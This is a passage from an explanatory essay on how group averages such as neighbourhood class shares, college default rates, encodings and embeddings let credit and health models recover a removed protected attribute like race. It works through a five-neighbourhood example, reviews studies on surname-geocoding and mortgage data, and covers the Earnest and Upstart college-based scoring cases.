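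With individual data, a researcher can estimate the two influences separately. Let *x* be 1 for a member of the class and 0 for anyone else, and let *p_g* be the class share of the person's neighbourhood:

risk = *a* + *b* × *x* + *c* × *p_g*

Within one neighbourhood, *p_g* is the same for everyone, so the difference between members and others is *b*, the *within-group slope*. Averaging the equation over a neighbourhood replaces *x* with *p_g* and gives

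default rate = *a* + (*b* + *c*) × *p_g*

The slope across neighbourhoods, or *between-group slope*, is therefore *b* + *c*. So *c*, the coefficient on the group mean, is the between-group slope minus the within-group slope.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group slope (*b*) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Coefficient on class share (*c*) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Between-group slope (*b* + *c*) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

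Group data show only the bottom row. Many other combinations would give the same total, including some in which members are less likely to default than their neighbours. If *b* were −0.10 and *c* were 0.20, members in E would default at 16% and others at 26%, and the neighbourhood's rate would still be 18%. Across the town, 11.1% of members and 13.8% of others would default, the reverse of what the averages seem to show. Wallace's vote in North Carolina followed this pattern.

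A coefficient on the group mean does not prove that the place changes anyone's behaviour. Suppose people with low savings, whatever their class, can afford to live only in E. Class share would then predict default even among people of the same class, though moving to E would not make anyone riskier. According to King's analysis of how groups form, sorting also biases Goodman's regression when people are sorted by the outcome, or by something closely tied to it, but not when they are sorted by class alone. Shively (1969), in *"Ecological" Inference*, suspected that such sorting was a common cause of the method's impossible estimates. Housing markets sort people by income, so a lender has good reason to expect this problem in neighbourhood data.

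### The opposite mistake

Robinson's article persuaded many researchers to distrust group data altogether. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a common belief in public health that grew out of this distrust: that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the truth. But these associations can also mislead if they ignore where people live. In Case 2, a researcher with individual records but no addresses would find that members default 3.7 points more often and might attribute the gap to the members themselves, when all of it comes from where they live.

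*Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) found something similar in the 1930 census. It modelled illiteracy using each person's race and birthplace together with their state's laws. The racial and immigrant make-up of the states could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between them. Illiteracy was higher in states with Jim Crow education laws, which required segregated schooling, and the effect was strongest for Black residents. Allowing for differences between states made the individual associations with race and birthplace considerably weaker, so part of Robinson's individual correlation of 0.203 reflected the states where Black Americans lived.

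In Harvard Medical School's account of the study, Subramanian calls Robinson's calculations "flawless" and objects only to the conclusion that Robinson and later researchers drew from them. In the same account, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, who wrote a commentary on the study, says people overinterpreted Robinson to mean that only individual data were worth analysing. The reanalysis doesn't justify using group averages in place of individual data, since it needed figures for each racial group within each state to separate the two influences.

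Greenland writes in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* that group data in general "identify neither contextual nor individual-level effects". A lender that knows which of its borrowers defaulted, but not which belong to the protected class, is limited in the same way. In E it would see that 18% of borrowers defaulted in both Case 1 and Case 2, and it could not compare members of the class with their neighbours. The class share would predict default equally well whether it stood in for the borrower's own membership or measured a real effect of the place. To tell which, the lender would need data on individual membership or an assumption that its group data cannot test.

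## How training shifts a removed attribute's effect onto group averages

If a lender deletes class membership from its data but keeps each neighbourhood's class share, training can move the whole effect of membership onto the class share. In Case 1, where membership raises the chance of default from 10% to 20% in every neighbourhood, a linear model with both features would learn

risk = 10% + 0.10 × *x* + 0 × *p_g*

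where *x* is 1 for a member and 0 for anyone else. The coefficient of 0.10 is the attribute's effect, β. The class share *p_g* gets a coefficient of zero because the neighbours' membership adds nothing once the model has the person's own.

Suppose the lender now deletes *x* and trains the model again. With a single feature left, the coefficient that minimises squared error is the covariance of that feature with the outcome (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together) divided by the feature's variance. Default in Case 1 depends on the neighbourhood only through membership, so

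coefficient on *p_g* = Cov(default, *p_g*) / Var(*p_g*) = β × Cov(*x*, *p_g*) / Var(*p_g*)

The average of *x* over a neighbourhood's residents is *p_g*, so the covariance of *x* and *p_g* equals the variance of *p_g*, which is 0.077 in the five-neighbourhood town. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the coefficient on the class share is the full β of 0.10. Predictions now range from 10.5% in neighbourhood A to 18% in neighbourhood E.

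The gap between the classes shrinks, though the coefficient does not. The average member's neighbourhood and the average non-member's differ in class share by η², the segregation index, so the gap between their average predictions is β times that difference:

surviving gap = β × η² = 10 points × 0.367 ≈ 3.7 points

If the lender had also deleted the neighbourhood data, the model would have predicted 13% for everybody and the gap would have been zero.

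Economists call this shift *omitted variable bias*. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) lists it among the ways incomplete training data can lead an algorithm to discriminate. Tschantz traces the use of this bias to explain proxies back to at least a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. The report warned that a variable in a model may act "in whole or in part" as a proxy for excluded ones such as race or income.

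The same coefficient of 0.10 appears in Case 2, where no effect has moved.

### Why the coefficient is not diluted

Class share is a poor measure of any one person's membership, and measuring a variable poorly usually weakens its coefficient. If a clerk misreads incomes at random, for example, the recorded incomes spread out more than the true ones, and the slope between recorded income and default flattens.

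A group average has a different kind of error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson. Each person's membership equals the local class share plus a personal deviation:

*x* = *p_g* + *u*

In neighbourhood E, *u* is 0.2 for each of the 160 members and −0.8 for each of the 40 others, which averages to zero. *u* also averages to zero in every other neighbourhood, so it has no correlation with *p_g*. It makes individual predictions less accurate but does not change the slope.

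The slope weakens if the lender turns the class share into a yes-or-no label. Suppose it labels everyone in E a member and everyone else a non-member. Actual members make up 80% of those labelled members and 17.5% of those labelled non-members, so the two groups' default rates are 18% and 11.75%, and the coefficient on the label is 0.0625 instead of 0.10. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes this mixing in audits where an algorithm assigns each person a single race from their name and address. People in a mostly Black or mostly White ZIP code are more likely to receive the label of the local majority, so the errors depend on where people live.

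### Averages that never mention the class

Lenders rarely put a class share in a model, but median income, school test scores or past default rates can do the same work. Let *q* be the best prediction of a neighbourhood's class share from whichever averages the model has. If those averages have no other connection with default, training produces

risk = 10% + 0.10 × *q*

For any quantity that is the same for everyone in a neighbourhood, the gap between the average member and the average non-member is its covariance with *p_g* divided by *p*(1 − *p*). For a best prediction, that covariance is the variance of *q*, or *R*² × Var(*p_g*), where *R*² is the fraction of the variation in class share that the averages jointly explain. The surviving gap is therefore

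β × η² × *R*²

If median income has a correlation of −0.8 with class share, *R*² is 0.64 and a linear model keeps a gap of about 2.3 points, out of a maximum of 3.7. If adding test scores raises the joint *R*² to 0.9, the gap grows to 3.3 points.

Past default rates are an especially good substitute. In Case 1, the underlying rates follow class share exactly, so *R*² is 1 and the full 3.7 points remain. Observed rates also vary by chance, which would reduce *R*² to roughly 0.6 if each rate came from only 200 past borrowers.

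Training may also divide the effect among several features, so that none has a large coefficient. Tschantz gives the example of two features that carry the same information. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, gives each half the weight. Lasso regression, which uses a different penalty, may give either one a coefficient of zero. If the town's data held two copies of the class share, ridge would give each a coefficient of about 0.05, and the gap would still be close to 3.7 points.

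### Who is misjudged

The model's errors depend on how a person differs from the neighbours:

| Person | True risk | Predicted risk | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member in A | 20% | 10.5% | −9.5 |
| Non-member in A | 10% | 10.5% | +0.5 |
| Member in E | 20% | 18% | −2 |
| Non-member in E | 10% | 18% | +8 |

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. It then refuses all 200 residents of E and nobody else, or 53% of the town's members and 6% of its non-members. The 40 non-members it refuses have the same true risk as the 660 it accepts. It also accepts 140 members whose true risk is 20%, including the ten in A, while refusing 160 others with the same risk because of their address.

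The usual accuracy check would not reveal this because the overestimates and underestimates cancel within each neighbourhood, so predicted and actual default rates match in all five.

### Area averages in health research

Health researchers often want a person's income or education but have only the area average, and use that instead. Geronimus, Bound and Neidert (1995), in *On the Validity of Using Census Geocode Characteristics*, tested this substitution by linking two national American surveys to census data and comparing area averages with people's own characteristics in models of general health and infant mortality. The averages tended to exaggerate the effects of the individual characteristics and controlled less well for confounding, where a third factor distorts the relationship between two others.

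Both results fit the derivation above. Berkson error does not dilute the coefficient on an average, so the coefficient includes the full individual effect, plus any effects of the place itself and of people sorting between places.

Averages control poorly for membership because they miss differences between neighbours. In the town, class share leaves 63% of the variance in membership uncontrolled. If renters were more likely than their neighbours to be members, a model with renting and class share would still assign part of membership's effect to renting.

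Geronimus and colleagues found that averages usually, but not always, exaggerated the individual effect, and that the size and direction of the bias varied between samples. An analyst therefore can't correct for it with a standard factor. An average would understate the individual effect if, for instance, living among more members of the class lowered a person's risk.

### Target encoding

Many models receive the name of a place, such as a postcode, rather than an average, but data preparation often converts the name into an average because most training methods need numbers. *Target encoding* replaces each category with the average outcome of its past cases, so a postcode becomes its historical default rate. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) describes target encoding as an industry standard for features with many categories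 and the default method in some widely used software.

In Case 1, target encoding would replace each neighbourhood's name with its default rate. The model would then keep the full 3.7-point gap, even without a class share or census figure in its inputs.

Categories with few cases give unreliable averages, so modellers usually pull them towards the overall average. This is called *smoothing*. *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (2026) uses a common version:

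encoded value = (*n* × local rate + *m* × overall rate) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of cases in the category and *m* is a constant, set to 30. Neighbourhood E would get 15% instead of 18% if it had 20 past borrowers, and 17.3% if it had 200.

A model can often undo smoothing and recover the class share. If all five neighbourhoods have 200 borrowers, smoothing moves their values closer together by the same proportion, and a coefficient of 1.15 instead of 1 restores the original predictions. Smoothing removes information only where some categories have far fewer cases than others.

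Mougan and colleagues encoded ethnicity in COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. Compared with leaving ethnicity out, this raised the AUROC by about 0.1 and made the disparities between ethnic groups up to ten times larger. Smoothing reduced the disparities in a linear model and a neural network but made almost no difference to boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. The researchers suggest this is because trees respond to the order of a feature's values and not to the distances between them. Adding random noise to the encoded values reduced the disparities in boosted trees, but heavy noise also lowered accuracy somewhat.

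These figures show how readily encoding passes on a category's effect, but they overstate what a postcode would pass on about ethnicity, because the encoded variable is ethnicity itself, with an η² of 1.

### Tree splits

A decision tree sorts people into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the local median income is below $40,000, and predicts each group's average outcome for its members. Four such questions can separate five neighbourhoods with different medians, so a tree can keep the full 3.7 points from median income, whereas a linear model kept 2.3.

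A decision tree needs very few splits to get close. In Case 1, the best single split separates E from the rest of the town and predicts 18% for E and 11.75% for the rest. That split already leaves a gap of 3.0 points between the classes.

Grouping places by outcome has much the same result. The fraud study used 590,540 records, with 13,553 categories in one column and 332 and 74 in two address columns. One of its methods ranks the categories by smoothed fraud rate and merges them into three, five or seven tiers to make the model easier to interpret. If a lender did this in the town and merged A, B and C into one tier, η² would fall only from 0.367 to 0.362. The merged neighbourhoods have similar default rates and therefore, in Case 1, similar class shares, so merging them gives almost no protection.

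### Embeddings of places and schools

An *embedding* represents a category as a list of numbers. In the fraud study, one method trains a small neural network to produce the numbers for each category, then passes them to boosted trees. Because training selects numbers that help predict the outcome, places or schools with similar outcomes tend to get similar lists. Where outcomes differ because of class membership, the lists will tend to vary with the share of people in each place or school who belong to the class.

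Other embeddings are ready-made. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes how an insurer can attach embeddings learned from satellite images to the addresses it covers, to distinguish properties by features such as slope, drainage and vegetation, which affect fire and flood risk. A single number in an embedding may have no identifiable meaning, so a reviewer reading the feature list would see no obvious proxy.

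Hendrix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place*, computed embeddings for 82,646 American census tracts with six models trained on satellite and other Earth observation data. To measure what the embeddings contain, they trained boosted trees to predict census figures from them and tested the trees on ten states excluded from the trees' training.

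| Census figure for the tract | Average *R*² |
|---|---|
| Homes occupied by owners or renters | 0.51 |
| Residents from a racial or ethnic minority | 0.41 |
| Unemployment | 0.06 |
| Income disparity | −0.03 |

The figure for minority residents, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.47 across the six models, is a measured value for the *R*² in the formula. If embeddings predicted the town's class shares equally well, a model that used only satellite images would still have a gap of 1.5 points. The gap might be larger for a lender whose customers live in the same states as its training data, since predicting for unfamiliar states is harder. The same embeddings contained very little information about unemployment, which a lender would have a better reason to use.

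### Graph networks

Averages over a person's contacts raise the same problem, even without geographic data. A *graph neural network* takes in people's features and a record of who is connected to whom. Each layer combines a person's own features with an average of their contacts' features, a step called *message passing*. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that people tend to connect with others of the same class, so repeated averaging can bring back an attribute that the modeller excluded.

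Averaging can also strengthen a weak predictor. In the earlier AUROC example, the feature's average was a fifth of a standard deviation higher in the protected class. If everyone has 25 contacts and 80% of them belong to the person's own class, averaging the feature over those contacts shrinks the difference between the classes from 0.20 to 0.12 standard deviations, but it shrinks the random variation between people to a fifth of its former size. The AUROC therefore rises from 0.56 to 0.66, and with 100 contacts it would be 0.80. If everyone's contacts were evenly split between the classes, the average would not help predict a person's class.

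*FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) reports how much the share of people who received the positive prediction from an ordinary graph network differed between classes. The gap was 3.5 percentage points in credit card data, 18.4 in data on reoffending, and 5.2 and 6.6 in two samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network. When the classes' average representations were equalised after every round of message passing, the gaps fell to between 0.2 and 3.5 points. That comparison doesn't isolate the contacts' contribution, because equalising the averages also removes differences that come from people's own features.

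Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of message passing in *BeMap*. They trained two networks on one of the Pokec samples without the sensitive attribute. The networks had the same size and structure, but only one used message passing. They then trained a simple classifier to recover the attribute from each network's internal representation. The classifier did no better than assigning everyone to the majority class when it used the network without message passing. It was much more accurate with the graph network for people whose contacts mostly belonged to the minority. *FairSIN* (2024) likewise found that message passing made the attribute leak more, even from features that its method had already tried to neutralise.

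The evidence has two limits. First, some of the standard graphs do not record social contacts. Lu and colleagues note that the links in the credit card data join people with similar spending and repayment, so a network averages over similar people, and the result depends on how researchers defined similarity. Second, connections do not always increase bias. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) cites some work in which a graph's structure reduced bias and other work in which it amplified bias, and calls reconciling the two an open problem.

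### When the effect does not move

Each factor in β × η² × *R*² can be close to zero. If the attribute has no effect on the outcome once the model has its other features, β is zero and training has no effect to shift onto the group averages. An average may still get a large coefficient, but only because it carries information about something other than the attribute.

Low segregation blocks the shift even when the attribute has a large effect. With the η² of 0.0008 for sex between neighbourhoods, a 10-point difference between men and women would shrink to less than a hundredth of a point. Large units can also block the shift.

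The averages can also add little to the predictions when individual features already explain the difference between the classes. If members of the class default more often only because they have less in savings, and the lender records savings, deleting membership changes no predictions. The gap between the classes remains at 10 points, but the model derives it from savings rather than from the neighbourhood.

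More often, individual features such as a surname carry part of the effect. If the features predict default only because they predict membership, the remaining gap is β multiplied by the fraction of the variance in membership that they jointly explain. Features that explained 60% would leave 6 of the original 10 points. The coefficient on the class share would usually fall as the surname took over some of its weight.

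In *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*, Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) tested both large geographic units and individual features. They predicted symptoms of postpartum depression among 332,970 American mothers without using race as an input. They gave each mother an embedding of her location, built from data such as search trends, weather and air quality. The most precise location available was the urban or rural part of her state, which divided the country into only 87 places.

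The embeddings contained a real signal, since they improved predictions in states the model had never seen and random numbers did not. But they recovered only 15% of the improvement from knowing each mother's own income and whether she had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. When the model already had those two facts, adding the embedding raised the AUROC by about 0.001, a gain indistinguishable from chance. The study used places as a stand-in for income rather than race, but the same limit applies to both, because an average over half a state gives a model little information about one resident, and even less when it already has her own records.

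## How fully real data sets encode a removed attribute

When a modeller deletes a forbidden attribute such as race, training can move the attribute's effect onto the remaining features only as far as those features predict it. How well they predict it varies in health and mortgage records, although textbooks suggest that a large enough data set will predict almost any attribute. Names and addresses reveal a lot about race, but once a model has both, a thousand more facts about a patient add little.

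### The textbook argument

*Classification* gives the textbook argument that many weak clues add up to a strong one. Suppose 55% of a protected class and 45% of everyone else visit a certain website. Learning that someone visits it multiplies the odds that they belong to the class by 55/45, or about 1.22, and learning that they don't visit it divides the odds by the same number.

In the five-neighbourhood town, where 30% of residents belong to the class, the odds start at 3 to 7. Given 200 such websites, a typical member visits 110 and skips 90. Each skip cancels one visit, leaving 20 visits that each multiply the odds by 1.22, or by about 55 in total. This raises the chance that the person is a member from 30% to 96%. With 1,000 websites, the surplus would be 100 visits, and the chance that the person is not a member would be about one in 200 million.

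Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the features are independent within each class, an assumption that Cheng and colleagues dispute. Browsing histories violate this assumption, since someone who visits one knitting site probably visits several. If all 20 surplus visits came from a single hobby, they would amount to one clue, and the chance of membership would be 34% instead of 96%.

Some data sets encode an attribute in a great many places. *Classification* imagines a start-up that predicts income from DNA. Ancestry correlates with income in the United States, so the model would use ancestry even if no one intended it, and deleting a few genetic markers would not prevent this. At the other extreme, the chapter notes, researchers may pick a small number of roughly independent features by hand, and the attribute may have no good substitute among them. Most commercial data sets fall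 between these extremes.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

*Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG) multiplies evidence in the same way, but from only two features. American regulators and researchers use it to estimate race when nobody has recorded it. For a person with surname *S* who lives in area *G*, the probability of race *R* is

P(*R* | *S*, *G*) = P(*R* | *S*) × P(*G* | *R*) / (the same product summed over all races)

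P(*R* | *S*) is the share of people with that surname who are of race *R*. The Census Bureau publishes this share for common surnames. P(*G* | *R*) is the share of all people of race *R* who live in the area. The only information the method uses about an individual is therefore which groups they belong to. It treats a surname like a neighbourhood, as a group with its own share of each race.

Take someone named Smith. By surname alone, the person has a 23.1% chance of being Black and a 70.9% chance of being White. Let the protected class in the town be Black residents, let everyone else be White, and treat the town as the whole population. Neighbourhood A is home to 10 of the 300 Black residents (3.3%) and 190 of the 700 White residents (27.1%), so for a Smith in A:

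Black: 0.231 × 0.033 = 0.0077

White: 0.709 × 0.271 = 0.192

P(Black) = 0.0077 / (0.0077 + 0.192) ≈ 4%

In all, 53.3% of the Black residents and 5.7% of the White residents live in Neighbourhood E. The products there are 0.123 and 0.041, so a Smith in E has a 75% chance of being Black.

The class shares alone would have given 5% and 80%, so the surname barely changes the answer. A more distinctive name can outweigh the address. People named Lopez are 92.9% Hispanic and 4.9% White. If Hispanic residents were the town's protected class, someone named Lopez would have a 70% chance of belonging to it even in A, and a 99% chance in E.

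*Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding* (BIFSG) adds the first name by multiplying each product by P(*F* | *R*), the share of people of race *R* who have first name *F*. In the mortgage records that supply these shares, about 1.5% of Black people and 2.7% of White people are named Michael. A Michael Smith in E therefore has a 63% chance of being Black, and one in A has a 2% chance.

BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live, and BIFSG also assumes that first name is unrelated to both. Cheng and colleagues note that these assumptions often fail. For instance, relatives who share a surname may live near each other, so surname and address provide some of the same evidence.

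### Accuracy by race

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues measured the accuracy of BIFSG on the records of about a million American patients who had reported their own race. In the table, precision is the share of patients assigned to a race who had reported that race. Recall is the share of patients who had reported a race whom the method assigned to that race.

| Self-reported race | Precision | Recall |
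|---|---|---|
| White | 89% | 95% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 81% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 82% | 62% |
| Black | 65% | 37% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 24% | 5% |

BIFSG misses almost two-thirds of Black patients. Many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among White Americans, such as Smith, so the estimate depends heavily on the address. As a result, BIFSG identifies Black patients who live in mostly Black areas but misses most of those who live elsewhere.

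The researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the same probabilities for patients whose race they knew. Precision for Black patients rose from 65 to 74%, but recall rose only from 37 to 40%. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, precision tripled to 75% while recall slipped to 4%.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the forest gained mostly by capturing curved relationships between the census probabilities and race. Relaxing the independence assumption did not seem to explain the improvement. When they added terms for combinations of names and places to a simpler model, logistic regression, it improved only slightly and stayed well behind the forest.

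A probability can also be useful without assigning anyone to a race if it is *calibrated*, meaning that 75 of every 100 people given a 75% chance of being Black are Black. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Decter-Frain, who used voter records from Florida, Georgia, North Carolina and California and found that machine learning produced better-calibrated estimates, particularly for Asian and Hispanic voters. They also cite work from the same year by Imai, Olivella and Rosenman on errors in the census tables. The census may undercount minorities in small areas, and its name tables leave out rarer surnames, which are more common in minority groups. These errors carry over into audits that rely on the estimates. Estimates from BIFSG gave 620 cases of asthma per 10,000 Asian and Pacific Islander patients, while the patients' own reports of race gave 753.

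### Adding a thousand features

The same study tests the textbook argument most directly. It used the American Family Cohort, which holds electronic records from family doctors in 47 states. After excluding patients without a recorded surname or self-reported race, Cheng and colleagues had 5,178,620 people, of whom 75% were White, 13% Hispanic, 9% Black and 2% Asian. American Indian and Alaska Native patients and Pacific Islanders each made up less than 0.5%.

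The researchers built 1,232 features, only 21 of which came from names and census block groups. The rest covered age, sex, marital status, state, smoking, preferred language, insurance, doctor visits, allergies, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures, and which of these facts were missing. The researchers trained six random forests on 80% of the patients, starting with names and block groups and adding one set of features each time, and tested them on the remaining 20%.

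The main measure was the *AUPRC*, the area under the precision–recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off for assigning people to a race becomes more lenient, so the area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect predictor scores 1. Random guessing scores the class's share of the population, 0.09 for Black patients, so the AUPRC does not overstate how well a model predicts small classes, as the AUROC can.

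With six races, there are two ways to combine the curves. *Micro* AUPRC pools the predictions for all patients and all races into one curve, which the White majority dominates. *Macro* AUPRC calculates a separate area for each race and averages them with equal weight.

| Features added | Number added | Micro AUPRC | Macro AUPRC | AUPRC for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and block group | 21 | 0.933 | 0.585 | 0.629 |
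| Demographic | 62 | 0.939 | 0.598 | 0.654 |
| Behavioural | 12 | 0.940 | 0.602 | 0.656 |
| Administrative | 32 | 0.942 | 0.610 | 0.662 |
| General health | 48 | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.670 |
| Diagnoses and procedures | 1,057 | 0.944 | 0.621 | 0.681 |

The 1,211 additional features raised micro AUPRC by 0.011, and more than half of that came from the 62 demographic ones. The 1,057 medical features added 0.001.

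The micro figures make race look easier to recover than it is. Giving every patient the same six probabilities, based on the population shares, would already score about 0.66. Even with every feature, the forest identified only 44% of Black patients and 7% of American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

There are over 68,000 diagnosis codes, too many to use at once, so Cheng and colleagues kept 1,000 that earlier research had linked to racial disparities or that were most strongly associated with race in their own training data. The result is more striking because this selection should have favoured the textbook argument.

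Diagnoses add so little because they overlap with each other and with the information in names and addresses. Diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure, for example, tend to occur together, and all are more common in poorer neighbourhoods. Location was also redundant in the postpartum depression study once the model had each mother's own income and insurance.

### What the patient study leaves open

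In the study, names and block groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.92 for Black patients, so race can still be predicted after it is removed from a data set. However, the study refutes the claim that any data set will reveal race almost perfectly if it is large enough.

Most lending and insurance models don't use surnames, so it matters more how well their other features predict race. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test without names and block groups. Accuracy rose with each added set of features but never matched that of names and block groups alone. They also cite a 2018 study of anonymised records from Chicago and New York, in which a neural network predicted race from demographic details and diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.83. Features that add little to a name and address can therefore still reveal a good deal about race when a model has neither.

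How much of a removed attribute a model can recover also depends on the quality of the records. Preferred language should be a strong clue to whether a patient is Hispanic, but the data listed Spanish for only 0.18% of patients, when 13% were Hispanic. Fewer than one patient in ten had immunisation records. A health insurer with more complete records might recover more.

Cheng and colleagues say their results cannot rule out redundant encoding in other kinds of data. They cite a model that used doctors' notes to distinguish Black from White patients with an AUROC of up to 0.83, though more than 40 physicians could not tell the patients' race from those notes. Models have also identified race from X-rays with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, without using any group average.

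The effect of race can survive even when a model cannot identify anyone's race with near certainty. In the town, neighbourhood alone preserved 3.7 points of a 10-point gap, though the best yes-or-no guesses based on it miss almost half of the group's members.

### Mortgage applications

Credit data are closer to the case that worries regulators, because lenders usually have an address and a financial history but don't use names to predict default. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis 2022) tested how well such data predict forbidden attributes, using mortgage application data compiled by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Lenders have long used most of the variables.

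Gillis removed one attribute at a time and predicted it from the other variables. The AUROC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the median for the Boston area, and 0.90 for marital status.

Gillis compared how well the mortgage variables and ZIP Code Tabulation Areas, the census version of postcodes, predicted whether an applicant was Black. The mortgage variables did better at nearly every cut-off. The AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.79. The article gives the higher figure for the ZIP areas, which contradicts its argument and its description of the curves, so the labels are probably swapped.

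Gillis concludes that intuition is a poor guide to which features are proxies. A set of ordinary financial variables, none of which looks like a proxy, predicted race better than the ZIP code, which lenders and lawyers treat as the classic proxy. Dropping the ZIP code would therefore leave plenty of information about race in the file. The result does not show that addresses generally predict race less well than finances do, because ZIP areas are larger than the block groups in the patient study and so reveal less about each resident.

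The Boston figures and the patient study are compatible because Gillis measured everything that a set of variables reveals about race, while Cheng and colleagues measured what extra variables add to a name and a precise location. Gillis considers the Boston figures a minimum, since today's lenders can also use data such as purchases and payment histories. The patient study is a reason to doubt that accuracy would keep rising as lenders add variables, but there is more room for improvement when a lender starts without surnames.

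Later evidence confirms that ordinary credit variables differ by race. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential American application data and found that minority applicants tended to have much lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means or the home's value. The government's automated underwriting systems, which don't receive the applicant's race, were also less likely to approve them. The differences in credit variables give them some power to predict race, but the gap in approvals doesn't establish that the systems inferred it, because a rule that rejected low credit scores would produce the same kind of gap.

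### Triangulation and flexibility

To find out whether a model infers race, a researcher has to separate that inference from the model's other advantages. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a better prediction method can affect racial groups differently. In *triangulation*, the model combines permitted features to infer a characteristic the lender excluded. With greater *flexibility*, it captures relationships between the permitted features and default that a simpler model missed.

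Case 1 of the town example, where default depends only on class membership, illustrates triangulation. A linear model that used median income kept 2.3 points of the gap between the classes, and a decision tree kept 3.7. Income helped predict default only by indicating membership, so the tree's extra 1.4 points came entirely from identifying members more accurately.

A more flexible model can widen the gap in predicted risk between members and non-members without inferring who is a member. Suppose the chance of default jumps when someone's debts exceed 40% of their income, and the jump is the same for both groups. A linear model fits a straight line through the jump and understates the risk just above 40%, while a tree can find the threshold and predict the higher risk. If more members than non-members have debts just above 40%, switching to the tree raises members' average predicted risk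 relative to that of non-members.

Giving the simpler model the attribute itself can distinguish the two. In Case 1, a linear model with class membership predicts default better than the tree, so the tree's advantage must have come from recovering membership. In the debt example, adding membership would not reproduce the jump at 40%, so the tree would keep most of its advantage.

Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In their model of the credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between groups, which they attributed mainly to the flexibility of the machine-learning models. A racial gap that grows after a lender adopts machine learning is therefore only weak evidence that the model has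 reconstructed race.

As lenders collect more data, triangulation may become more common for some attributes but not others. Gillis argues that race often predicts default because it correlates with things the lender can't see, such as wealth. If the lender records wealth directly, inferring race improves the model's predictions less, even if the added data makes race easier to infer. Age and marital status may affect a borrower's future income or ability to repay more directly, so inferring them would still improve predictions even with better financial data. Gillis warns that for attributes like these, a model without the attribute could eventually become indistinguishable from a model with it.

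## Systems that scored people by their school or neighbourhood

Lenders, insurers, an exam regulator and a state education department have scored people partly by averages for their college, school or neighbourhood. It is often unclear whether such an average stood in for people's own characteristics or measured a real effect of the place. These possibilities correspond to Case 1 in the five-neighbourhood town, where only a person's own class membership affects default, and Case 2, where only the neighbourhood does. The evidence on this is best for Wisconsin's dropout predictions and scarcest for two American lenders.

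### Earnest and college default rates

The student lender Earnest scored applicants for refinancing and offered better interest rates to those with higher scores. Until September 2017, the score was based partly on the college default rate, officially the *Cohort Default Rate*. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, people at Earnest chose the features and weights that they expected to predict default. Weights chosen this way may be far too large, whereas training can correct a weight that doesn't fit past repayments.

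The settlement doesn't specify how many Black and Hispanic applicants the rate allegedly penalised, or how much it harmed them. Earnest may not have known either, since the Attorney General alleges that the company never tested its models for unequal effects.

Some applicants may also never have learned that their college counted against them. Staff who declined an application chose the reason from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational features, and staff picked another reason if the real one was missing.

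The default rate may have had an effect even after Earnest dropped it. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. A model trained on past decisions can reproduce a feature's effect without using the feature. The settlement doesn't specify whether Earnest made those refinancing decisions before September 2017.

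Earnest denies the allegations and says it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, which also covers unrelated allegations, including that it automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. Its models may no longer use the default rate or a ranking of colleges, and it must test them every year for unequal results.

Finding out what the default rate measured would require comparing borrowers with similar finances from different colleges, and borrowers of different races from the same college. The settlement includes neither comparison. The Attorney General's case was based on unequal results, so it didn't depend on whether or why the rate predicted default.

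### Upstart and college test scores

The online lending platform Upstart also used college averages, but in a machine-learning model. It grouped colleges by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that applicants from minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, the two sides and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to monitor the model. The firm took no position on the original dispute in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

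Before the monitoring began, Upstart stopped using test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income instead. Students take admission tests before college, so their scores can't measure what a college does for them. Graduates' incomes may reflect that effect, but they also depend on who enrolled.

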